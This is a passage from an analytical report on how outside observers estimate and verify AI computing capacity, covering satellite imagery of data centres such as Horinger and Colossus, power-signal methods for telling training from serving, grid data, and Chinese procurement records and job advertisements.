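Cottier and Bye then compared the buildings' opening dates with estimates of Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months from sale to use. They concluded that the three buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and about 8,000 910Bs. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so the 910Cs are equivalent to roughly 80,000 H100s, and all the chips together to about 81,000. As a check, they calculated that Horinger would have used 11% of all the 910Cs sold by then, which seems believable for one of China's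 largest AI sites.

The 90% range for the total runs from 36,000 to 141,000. Only the cooling estimate comes from the photographs. The occupancy rate is an average for the whole zone and may not fit Huawei's buildings, and the chip types come from sales estimates.

A site's compute can depend more on its chip type than on its megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site had 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 946 megawatts in August 2026. With the same Nvidia chips, Horinger's 170 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents, around two and a half times the estimate for Huawei's chips. An observer who was wrong about whether Huawei had obtained Nvidia chips would be wrong about Horinger's compute by the same factor, even with an accurate count of its cooling fans.

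Compute per megawatt can also vary within one company. Google's first Omaha building opened in April 2024 with an estimated 40,000 H100-equivalents. The third probably opened in June 2026 with 111,000, on the same 79 megawatts, because Google's newer chips do more work per watt. If Google replaced the chips in the first building with the newer ones, the building's compute could almost triple without any change visible to a satellite.

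### Is the building running?

A finished building may stand empty for months, so observers look for signs that its equipment is working. In cold or damp air, water vapour may be visible above a cooling tower. A satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment, so coloured ghosts appear around a fan in the image only if it is spinning. Cars outside the entrance are another sign, though they may belong to builders rather than staff.

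At Horinger, these signs helped to date each building's opening. In March 2026, the fourth building had new cooling towers, but no vapour was visible above them and a crane still stood over the roof, so Epoch AI judged that the building wasn't yet running at full capacity. In May, coloured ghosts appeared around the fans and cars were parked in front, and Epoch AI counted the building as operational. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* calls the same combination strong evidence that two of Meta's buildings are in use.

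Many opening dates in Epoch AI's directory are based on weaker evidence than this. The third Omaha building, which holds more than half of the site's listed compute, was almost complete in the latest image, from May 2026, and the researchers assume that it opened at the end of June. The assumption is reasonable because construction tends to follow a pattern, but a reader who treats the directory's "current compute" as observed will be too confident.

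### How accurate are the estimates?

Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were almost exactly right in both. When compared with other figures, such as estimates from the number of chips, its cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of those figures. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For Horinger, estimated at 170 megawatts, this gives an 80% range of about 120 to 240 megawatts.

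These results probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat. The largest error was originally higher, and the researchers then adjusted the model using the same reference figures, so the range of 77% to 118% doesn't come from a test on new sites. Product specifications also suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The researchers haven't found an error that large, but they have few known figures to check against.

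Mistaking the type of cooling can cause a bigger error than miscounting the fans. When the researchers first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site, they took its cooling units for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts. This was unrealistic for a building of that size, so they knew something was wrong, and they later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. They might not have noticed an estimate that was only 50% too high.

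The method can also fail when there are no visible cooling fans to count. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious ones outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips. The campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, is made up of these buildings and has over 1,000 megawatts of IT power, making it one of the largest AI sites in the world. An observer who looked only for heavy external cooling would miss it.

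Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* uses air permits to estimate the site's power and finished roofs to estimate when its buildings started running. It assumes that the first seven buildings were running because their roofs had been finished for over five months. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud division said in an interview that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana, which was consistent with those seven buildings. This supports the roof rule, although the confirmation came from the site's owner.

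Epoch AI expects designs like Amazon's to become less practical as chips draw more power. But Amazon presumably chose its design for engineering reasons, and an operator with something to hide would have more reason to use a similar one. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that concealment can suppress the signs visible to satellites, but doesn't estimate how much would be needed.

The share of the world's AI compute on Epoch AI's list of sites rose from an estimated 15% in November 2025 to 46% in December 2026. The researchers find most sites through news and announcements, so the missing ones are disproportionately small and obscure. The method is therefore much better at measuring known sites than at finding ones that have been kept quiet.

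### Checking what companies announce

An observer checking a specific claim needs few of these estimates. In October 2024, Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had begun building a 100-megawatt AI site in Ajman. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's statements with satellite images. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement showed an outlined perimeter and disturbed ground, so the claim that construction had begun was true.

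On 21 April 2025, Khazna said the building's steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel visible from above was only nearing completion in late August. The analyst admits that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had also said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it was giving December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase. The analyst had thought the original schedule unrealistic, since most data centres take 18 to 30 months.

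The Federation's other case is Colossus 1 in Memphis, which generates electricity with gas turbines on site. According to the Federation, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines. In spring 2025, campaigners arranged a flight over the site and photographed 35 turbines. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines.

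This worked because turbines stand outdoors, are easy to count, and were subject to a public numerical limit. Few rules about AI itself can be checked this way. A limit on the size of a training run, for example, applies to computation on the chips, which nobody can photograph. Even the turbine count showed only how many xAI had installed, not how many it was running at any one time.

Aeroplanes and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, and from an angle, so they can show the sides of buildings. The campaigners could fly over Memphis because it is in an open country, but a government that wanted aerial photographs of a rival's data centres would need the rival's consent or a covert flight, so it would usually have to rely on satellites.

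The Federation wrote partly in answer to Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two AI compute researchers who argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a site has, what type they are, and how much electricity they use. The Federation accepts that images can't show the chips but thinks they are valuable for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity.

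Epoch AI's later work suggests that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power, at least for large sites with visible cooling. They were mostly right about chips. Epoch AI can estimate the chips at Horinger only because it also has estimates of what Huawei produced and sold, which don't come from photographs. The Federation suggests that images of a half-built hall might show where the rows of racks will go. This would help estimate the number of racks, but not what the operator puts in them.

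### Who uses the site, and for what work?

Photographs can sometimes identify the company that built a site, as they did in Mississippi, because large companies reuse their designs. It is harder to identify who uses the site. Epoch AI's entry for Omaha lists Google as the chips' owner and "Google DeepMind (speculative)" as the user. This is a sensible guess, since Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory, but Google also uses chips for its own products and its cloud customers, and the cooling towers would look the same whichever of them was using the building.

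Epoch AI names Anthropic at New Carlisle without that label. It lists SpaceXAI, which owns the chips, as a user of Colossus 2, along with Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor. An image can't show how the three companies divide the site, and it wouldn't show a change in the division unless the new users needed different equipment outside.

Images are even less useful for telling training from serving. At Horinger, Huawei's documents describe servers designed mainly for both training and running large models, so even good evidence about the equipment doesn't show which the servers are used for. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many different users and applications.

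Remoteness is weak evidence that a site is for training, because being close to customers matters little for most uses. Epoch AI points out that models take far longer to process a request than the data takes to cross the globe. A signal can travel halfway round the world through optical fibre in about a tenth of a second, while a chatbot may take many seconds to write an answer.

Companies mainly build data centres where they can get a lot of electricity quickly, which in the United States often means the Midwest and the South. In China, government strategy also matters, and Guizhou, for example, has dozens of data centres because the state has encouraged companies to build in rural provinces. A remote site is therefore about as likely to serve customers as to train models, and its location should barely change the odds. An expensive site inside a city might be some evidence that a facility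 serves customers, since a few services need very fast responses, which would give a company a reason to pay for the location.

Links between buildings are a better clue in principle. During a large training run, the chips have to exchange results constantly, so a company that wants to use several buildings for one run needs very fast connections between them. Customers' requests are mostly independent of each other, so separate buildings with ordinary connections can handle them. Unusually large amounts of fibre between a company's buildings would therefore be some evidence that it wanted the option of training across all of them.

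A photograph would rarely show whether a network connects the buildings. The cables usually run underground, and a trench is visible only briefly during construction and could also be for water or power. Epoch AI's overview of its directory, *data centers*, counts buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one site whether or not they are connected, so the directory can't answer the question either.

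Finding no links between buildings wouldn't rule out training, because one building may be enough. Each of the first seven buildings at New Carlisle has about 43,000 H100-equivalents. At a third of full speed, one of them could reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about four days.

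## Can electricity use tell training a model from running one?

Training and serving a model use power differently from one second to the next, which a photograph of a building's power equipment can't show. In 2026, several researchers tested whether electrical measurements could tell the two apart, with very good results. But the tests used single chips, small groups of chips or simulated data centres, and few outside observers have access to a meter.

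### Why training has a rhythm

To train a large model, thousands of chips work on separate batches of data and then stop to exchange results, so they can all adjust the model in the same way. They draw more power while they calculate and less while they wait for the exchange. No chip can start the next round until the slowest one has finished, so power use rises and falls across the whole group at once.

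Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled this load using published measurements. In their model, each round lasts about a second. Calculation takes up 55% to 80% of the round, and power falls by about 30% for the rest. They couldn't check the model in detail against a real facility because companies keep the detailed measurements private.

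*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the power swings at about 67 megawatts for 100,000 H100 chips, roughly the number that the imaginary 150-megawatt site could hold. This is close to the maximum, since it implies that each chip's power falls by about 600 of its 700 watts. With Ko and Zhu's 30%, the swing would be nearer 23 megawatts.

Swings this large are possible only because the chips' power use rises and falls together. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured training jobs on up to 64 H100s and found that the fluctuations grew in direct proportion to the number of servers. If the servers had fluctuated independently, eight times as many servers would have produced less than three times the fluctuation.

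Serving has no such shared schedule. Customers' requests arrive at different times and need answers of different lengths, so the group of requests on a server changes at every step. A server draws a short burst of power to read a request, then less power for longer to write the answer. Across thousands of servers, most of these ups and downs cancel out. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that serving doesn't create the repeated, facility-wide swings that training does. It adds that large training runs also pause regularly to save their progress, when power drops steeply for tens of seconds.

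Over a whole day, the difference is much less clear. Vercellino and colleagues used records of requests to Microsoft's cloud to simulate a small serving site. Its load rose after nine in the morning, fell after ten at night and was lower at weekends. But a simulated site that only trained models had a daily pattern too, because its users submitted more jobs during the day. Both patterns faded when the sites were busy.

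Many sites also mix the two kinds of work, as Runway does when it gives its researchers the chips that customers don't need at night. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (Majumder, Yu and Xie, 2026) modelled sites where queued jobs, such as training runs, fill the capacity that customers leave free. The total load was often steadier than at a site that did only one kind of work. A flat daily curve could therefore come from a training site, a busy serving site or a mixture, and hourly electricity figures would be weak evidence of which one it was.

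### Measuring a single chip

The most detailed measurements come from *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026). Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. The probe senses the magnetic field around the cables, so it doesn't depend on the chip's software. They ran each of 17 openly available models in four ways, one for serving and three for different forms of training. They also tested 25 other states, such as scientific calculations and an idle chip. They made ten five-second recordings of each combination of model and use and of each other state, 930 in total.

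They then built a classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples. It identified whether a recording showed AI work and, if so, whether that work was training or serving. On models that weren't in its training examples, it was right about which of the three categories applied 97% of the time.

The clearest sign of training was a change in the chip's power use when it updated the model, because it spends most of an update moving data to and from memory. The researchers made sure that every training recording included at least one complete update. At a real site, a training round might last longer than five seconds, so a five-second recording could miss the update.

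Nvidia chips also have built-in sensors and counters that report readings such as power, temperature and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) collected nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data centre chip. Its classifier only had to decide whether a chip was training a model, and it was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other work.

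Those figures give a likelihood ratio of about 32. If an observer starts with odds of 1:4 that a chip is training, one flag raises the probability to 89%. This applies only to the chip that was measured, so an observer would have to sample many chips to judge a site.

The readings pass through software that the operator controls, so the operator could replace them with false ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that their result holds only if tamper-resistant hardware protects the readings. Without that hardware, the method suits a cloud company checking its own customers, because a customer who rents chips normally can't alter what the company collects. It is much less useful to a government that doesn't trust the cloud company.

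### Measuring a whole site

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the once-a-second rhythm in a whole site's power supply. The rhythm is faint on a single chip because it has no other chips to wait for. On an Nvidia A100, it was a few watts out of about 370.

The study used simulated recordings because it had none from a real facility. It used Ko and Zhu's model of training and its own model of serving. In some simulations the site's main job was a training run, and in others it was serving customers. Both kinds also included a few small training jobs running in the background.

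The rhythm of a real training run drifts because an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow every round. A standard test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of the simulated runs when the rhythm held steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The researchers instead used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a signal as its frequency changes. They set the alarm threshold so that 1% of five-minute windows from serving sites would cause false alarms. At that threshold, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, even when the rhythm drifted a lot.

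This method would work with a fairly simple meter. Two readings a second were enough, if each averaged the power over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. An hourly total would combine about 3,600 rounds of training and hide the rhythm.

Mixed work at a site seems to be less of a problem for this method than for the daily curve. In simulations, the method detected the training run every time, even when the run made up only a fifth of the load. Operators can weaken the signal if they accept slower or less efficient training, but the method still detected 87% of runs within a day against the most effective disguise tested.

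### Three false alarms a day

A day has 288 five-minute windows, so with a 1% false-alarm rate, a site that only serves customers would produce about three false alarms a day on average. If the windows are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is about 94%. A regulator watching 500 such sites would get about 1,440 false alarms a day.

A site that trained all day should have about 276 of its 288 windows flagged, so a day with only three flagged windows is overwhelming evidence against a day-long training run. A single flagged window is about 96 times as likely at a training site as at a serving site. Taken alone, it would raise the odds of training from 1:4 to 24:1, but that calculation leaves out the other 287 windows.

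Pooling the windows takes the quiet ones into account. Suppose the regulator flags a site only if it produces at least ten alarms in a day. A serving site would reach ten by chance on fewer than one day in a thousand, so with 500 such sites the regulator would wrongly flag about one every two or three days. The rule would also catch runs that are hard to detect, since a run that triggered the alarm in only a tenth of the windows would still produce about 29 alarms in a day.

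Kimpson and colleagues used a more refined rule, which keeps a running score and can flag a site at any time. They designed it for a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. When they tested it on 2,000 simulated serving sites for a day each, it wrongly flagged three.

### Rhythms without training, and training without a rhythm

Pooling corrects only for random errors. The method detects a regular schedule, whatever computation produces it, and some sites that aren't training models may have one. Servers that only read customers' prompts can fall into a regular cycle when they are constantly busy, and so can servers working through a large batch of stored requests and some scientific programs. Such a site could trigger the alarm in most windows, day after day, and pooling would make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

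Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of serving sites have a rhythm like this. A flag then multiplies the odds that a site is training by at most 20, however long the observer watches. Odds of 1:4 would rise to at most 5:1, or an 83% probability. Nobody knows the true share of serving sites with such a rhythm. The 1% false-alarm rate comes from a model of serving that the researchers hadn't checked against measurements, so a real site could produce many more false alarms.

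Some training might also have a weaker rhythm, particularly reinforcement learning, because much of its computation is the same as in serving. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and serving may become harder to tell apart as they converge. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded no reinforcement learning, and Kimpson and colleagues didn't simulate any, so their high detection rates may not apply to it.

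Even a correct detection of training doesn't show how large the run is, which matters because most rules apply only above a threshold. Total energy doesn't settle the question, because the energy a chip needs for one operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work a power record would fail to rule out on A100 chips. In the worst case, it was 116% of what the chips could do in that time at the declared kind of arithmetic, a figure that can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. In the most favourable case, in which the verifier had extra information and could rerun the declared work, it fell to about 6%.

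### Checking what an operator has declared

An inspector could also check whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared, rather than whether it is training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this in November on one H200, with 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. Kimpson's program learned only what these looked like and flagged anything else as suspicious, so it needed no examples of training.

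Kimpson then hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among the answers. The program caught all of them, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the chip was busy for only about 29 minutes of that time. There were no false alarms in those 29 minutes, but the true rate on a busy chip could still be as high as six an hour.

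An alarm here means that the chip appears to be running an undeclared task, which may not be training. The program also raised alarms almost constantly while the chip ran harmless non-AI work. It could flag a declared task every time if the inspector's recordings left that task out, as happened when Kimpson left out prompt reading. In another check, the program used a reference recorded in about four minutes on one day and wrongly flagged 29% of the answer writing on other days. All the AI tasks used one small model, but a commercial site may serve many models and would have to declare them all.

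The method also needs the operator to declare its work and let someone record it, so it could support an inspection but is no use to an outside observer.

### Who can read the meter?

Gargiulo and Kulp's probe has to go around the cables inside a server. An observer who can get that close could probably learn more by questioning the staff. A meter on the site's supply line is more realistic, but it still requires access to the line. Newspapers and foreign governments don't have that access unless the operator grants it, though a government could also get it covertly.

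The local utility may have access, since it usually owns the line and the equipment at the far end. It also has its own reasons to watch for the rhythmic power swings, which pass through the substation to the point where the site joins the grid and can damage equipment (*From Barrier to Bridge*, 2026). *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers* (Jenkins, 2026), a blog post for the US Department of Energy, describes two kinds of instrument for detecting them. Grid companies already use phasor measurement units, which track voltage, current and frequency at important points on the grid. These detect slow oscillations well but miss or distort fast ones. Point-on-wave recorders capture both, but produce so much data that utilities struggle to send and store it.

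*Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, 2026) lists oscillations from AI training in two ranges, 0.1 to 1 and 5 to 59 cycles a second. The once-a-second rhythm is at the top of the slower range, so a utility with a phasor unit, the slower instrument, near a site could perhaps recognise a large training run today. The paper is about protecting the grid, so a utility that wanted to identify training would need to test the method on sites whose work it already knew.

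A meter at the grid connection measures only electricity from the grid, so the utility sees only part of the load if a site generates much of its own power, as Colossus 1 has done with gas turbines. Even if a utility recognised a training run, it might not be free to tell anyone, because large data centre companies treat their electricity use as a business secret.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* notes that slow power oscillations, between 0.1 and 0.7 cycles a second, can spread across a whole interconnected grid. An instrument hundreds of miles away might therefore pick up a trace of a training run. That trace alone wouldn't show which site it came from, or even that the source was a data centre, because faulty equipment at a power station can cause the same kind of oscillation.

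### What do public grid data reveal?

Wholesale electricity prices are public, and a large new data centre may raise them. *Certificates without Electrons?* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) examines PJM, the grid that serves 65 million people in 13 states, and estimates that AI activity raised prices by about 25% in the zone around Chicago and by 1.9% in the American Electric Power zone.

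The larger figure is doubtful. The study estimates how readily power stations in each zone increase output when prices rise. By its own formula, a 25% price rise in the Chicago zone would require demand to grow by about 800%.

Even if the estimates were right, they wouldn't help an observer work out what a site does, because the researchers assumed what the sites were doing. They took the release dates of well-known models and the locations of the companies' data centres, and treated the months before a release as training and the months after it as serving. None of the training sites they could identify was in PJM, so the price estimates don't come from places where they knew training had happened.

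The results for power stations suggest that prices couldn't separate training from serving anyway. Each fossil-fuel generator near AI data centres produced an estimated 6.3 extra megawatt-hours every hour in the period before a release and 5.2 in the period after. Because these effects are so similar, a rise in demand would barely change the odds between training and serving, even if the observer knew which company had caused it.

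## What do purchases and job advertisements reveal?

A company has to order chips and hire engineers before its data centre draws any power, so purchases and job advertisements can reveal a project well before there is a building to photograph or a load to measure. They can also include a written description of the project's purpose, which an observer can't get from cooling towers or a power meter. But they record what someone wanted to buy or whom they wanted to hire, and plans often change.

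### What purchase records contain

When a government body buys something through a public process, it usually publishes a request or tender that describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. After choosing a winner, it usually publishes an award notice with the company's name and often the price. It may publish an amendment or cancellation if the plan changes, but it usually publishes nothing when the goods arrive.

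An observer who counts requests as purchases, or awards as deliveries, will overestimate how much equipment the buyer has. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, collected 66,207 procurement records that the Chinese military and state-owned arms companies published between March and December 2020. The records included 21,086 award notices and 2,845 notices of changes or annulments.

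Private companies don't have to publish tenders, so observers depend more on sales figures and land deals. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. That connects the chips to a company, but not to a building. A land record identifies a place, but the named buyer may be a company set up to make the purchase. Google, for example, used the name Sharka LLC when negotiating for a data centre site in Midlothian, Texas. Land also costs a small fraction of what the chips on it would cost, so a company can afford to buy sites it may never use.

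### Counting Chinese military AI contracts

Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, used CSET's collection to study AI purchases by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. They started with 18,354 award notices that had public details, for items from toilet seats to combat drones. Of these, 523 had at least one of 14 broad terms, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" or "learning", in their titles. The researchers removed 180 that had little to do with AI, since a search for "learning" also finds military education. The remaining 343 contracts were 1.9% of the total.

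Only 3,726 of the 18,354 notices came from the PLA's service branches. Most of the others came from arms companies and their subsidiaries, and the rest from regional commands and military research institutes. "Military" therefore covered a wide range of buyers, some of which also make civilian products.

The 205 AI contracts that listed a price were worth $240,000 on average, or about $49 million in total. The researchers nonetheless estimated that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, apparently by applying AI's 1.9% share of the public contracts to the PLA's equipment budget of about $86 billion. This assumes that AI accounts for the same share of the budget. They call the result a minimum because, they reason, the most expensive AI projects are probably secret. That is plausible, but the contracts they found don't establish it.

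McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, studied 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. The researchers counted a purchase as military based on who published the notice, usually the PLA and sometimes a state-owned arms company.

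Each purchase's title was matched against lists of keywords, and a language model separately judged whether the purchase was related to AI. When the two disagreed, a person decided. This method probably counted some ordinary purchases as AI-related. The keywords included "data", "server" and "experiment", and the language model's definition covered anything that "may involve" AI, so the two could easily agree on a purchase that had little to do with AI.

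The study found 1,560 organisations that had won contracts and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two. Of these, 243 were companies that didn't describe themselves as state-owned, and they won 764 contracts. An observer who watched only the traditional arms makers would have missed all of those contracts. The researchers relied on what companies disclosed about their ownership, and they think many of the 243 have hidden or informal ties to the state.

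Award notices give little detail about what the buyer will do with the product, but requests give more. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined over 9,000 requests from the same two years. Some asked for tools to make and detect deepfakes, and others for ways to detect American ships and submarines. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. None was for a major weapons system.

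The 2021 study sorted its contracts by use. ChinAI, a newsletter quoted in CSET's *IBM Watson Leaves China in Defeat* (2021), pointed out that an AI research assistant had at first disagreed with half of the researchers' choices. Probasco and colleagues didn't count requests by use, because some were too vague and others covered several tasks. That was probably wise, but the requests are no longer online and the researchers don't cite individual ones, so other analysts can't easily check their reading.

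### Does a military buyer mean a weapons site?

If a notice shows that a military unit has bought AI chips, the chips could be for weapons, but they could also be for managing warehouses, translating documents or running hospitals. In the 2021 study, 38 of the 343 AI contracts were for maintenance and logistics, such as software that predicts when a machine will fail. Another 121 were for vehicles, mostly aircraft, 63 for intelligence and surveillance, and 29 for information operations and electronic warfare. The other 92 were for training, command systems or target recognition, or fitted no category.

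NDTV's *Explained* (2025) reported that Reuters had reviewed more than 100 Chinese tenders and academic papers that mentioned Nvidia's H200 chip. In August 2025, the PLA Air Force Medical University in Xi'an sought eight of these chips for medical AI and biosurveillance research. Biosurveillance usually means watching for disease outbreaks, which a civilian hospital might also do. McFaul and colleagues left medical purchases out of their count, so their data can't be used to estimate how often military buyers want AI for fighting.

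The size of an order can rule out some explanations. An H200 performs about as many operations a second as an H100. Eight H200s running at a third of full speed would therefore take about 60 years to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the university was not planning to train a leading general-purpose model. But a small order doesn't rule out weapons, because a program that recognises ships in radar images might need only a few chips.

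The wording of a request is much better evidence of its purpose than the buyer's name. A logistics office and a weapons laboratory might both order eight H200s, so the order does little to show which one is buying. Probasco and colleagues found a request for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances greater than 200 miles. A logistics office would be unlikely to ask for that. From this request, an observer would know what one unit wanted, but not whether it got a working system or which data centre, if any, would run it.

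Journalists and analysts can also broaden the label "military" by combining categories. According to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, about a fifth of Nvidia's partners in China had tried to supply organisations affiliated with the PLA or on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist. The United States also puts companies on that list for reasons other than military ties, such as helping to monitor ethnic minorities, so at most a fifth had tried to supply the military.

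### Bloomberg's data centres in the desert

In July 2025, Bloomberg reported on a much larger set of planned purchases, found in investment approvals, tenders and company filings. According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, the plans covered 39 data centres, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai in western China. The centres were to hold more than 115,000 H100 and H200 chips, which US export rules barred from China. About 80,500 of the chips would go to a single compound in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. Running at a third of full speed, those chips could reach the AI Act's threshold in a little over two days.

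Bloomberg confirmed that construction was under way at Yiwu but could not confirm that any chips had arrived. The documents didn't explain how the companies would get the chips. Bloomberg reported finding no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned chips or could do so, and no evidence that smaller numbers had gone to central sites. The reporters asked eight data centre operators in Yiwu for interviews, but all ignored the request, refused, or agreed and then cancelled.

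American officials doubted the Yiwu plan. People familiar with US smuggling investigations told Bloomberg that they knew of no network able to deliver over 100,000 banned chips to one place, and two senior officials from the Biden administration estimated that China had about 25,000 in total. That figure now looks far too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A shortage of smuggled chips in China is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss the plan, though the estimate isn't evidence that any of them went to Yiwu.

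The plan may also overstate the chips, because an applicant might name the most impressive ones to win approval. Local officials were offering investors in Xinjiang a 20% discount on electricity, along with other benefits. Many approved projects are also years from completion and may never be finished. In Inner Mongolia, another region with cheap power, projects already operating account for 7.46% of the planned investment in computing, according to Trivium China (2026). Some of the rest may be on schedule, but an observer who treated the plans as finished sites would overestimate the region's investment in operating projects about thirteenfold.

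Reuters found a June 2025 tender from Urumqi Jiangsuan for a computing hub in Xinjiang that would combine over 8,000 Nvidia H200s with 12,000 Nvidia gaming chips and 4,500 servers containing Huawei chips. If the company can't get the H200s, it could presumably build a similar hub with more Huawei chips, and the finished building might look much the same in a satellite image.

### Hidden buyers and rented chips

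The Bloomberg case is unusual because the companies openly named the banned chips. Other buyers hide them inside larger orders. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of contracts worth millions of dollars (C4ADS, 2026). Regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the orders, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026).

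The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes a contract that a search of titles would probably miss. In late 2022, a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded about $354,000 for building work, and the required items included four Nvidia workstations. The article draws on WireScreen's review of over 3,800 tenders. WireScreen is a company that analyses Chinese business records. PLA units and academies had asked for specific models of chip or computer 540 times, but the records don't show whether the restricted ones arrived. Nvidia called the idea that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" silly. The company has an interest in saying so, but small orders like these are poor evidence of dependence.

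*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), which is WireScreen's own account, traced 374 companies involved in these purchases. Some were shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide the real buyer. Many records also listed servers as Chinese products even though they contained American chips. Most of the award notices McFaul and colleagues studied name the winner and up to three bidders, but these names don't show which subcontractors the winner will buy from.

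Ownership can be just as unclear for the largest buyers. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports that C4ADS cites. C4ADS thinks some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, but it hasn't established this.

A buyer can avoid most of these records by renting. In December 2025, the School of Cyberspace Security at Beihang University in Beijing, which has a long history of defence research, published a tender to rent computing power equal to that of H200s. A private company wouldn't have to publish one. The rented chips might also be in another country, and sales figures would show their owner rather than their user.

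ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up China's compute from four sources and estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' public accounts |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | News reports and a simulation |
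| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Tenders, reports on foreign sites and a simulation |

The largest source is also one of the least certain, and over a third of the total is outside China. A single piece of news can change these estimates considerably. ChinaTalk raised its estimate of the compute smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after a plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China came to light. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models need, also came to about 2.8 million. This agreement makes the total more credible, but neither method shows what any particular buyer does with its chips.

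### Reading job advertisements

Job advertisements are harder to disguise than purchases because an employer has to describe the work well enough to attract people who can do it. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) used this reasoning in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* to infer the strategies of Chinese AI companies. An advertisement may reveal where a project is, which skills it needs, whether its staff need security clearances, and roughly when the work will start.

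In April 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek advertised several senior jobs in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap power and a cool climate. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) took the advertisements as evidence that the company planned to build a data centre there. They also changed the mind of an informed analyst, Xu (2026), who wrote in *Why is DeepSeek Hiring in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia?* that until recently he or she had assumed DeepSeek's data centres were mainly in Hangzhou and Beijing.

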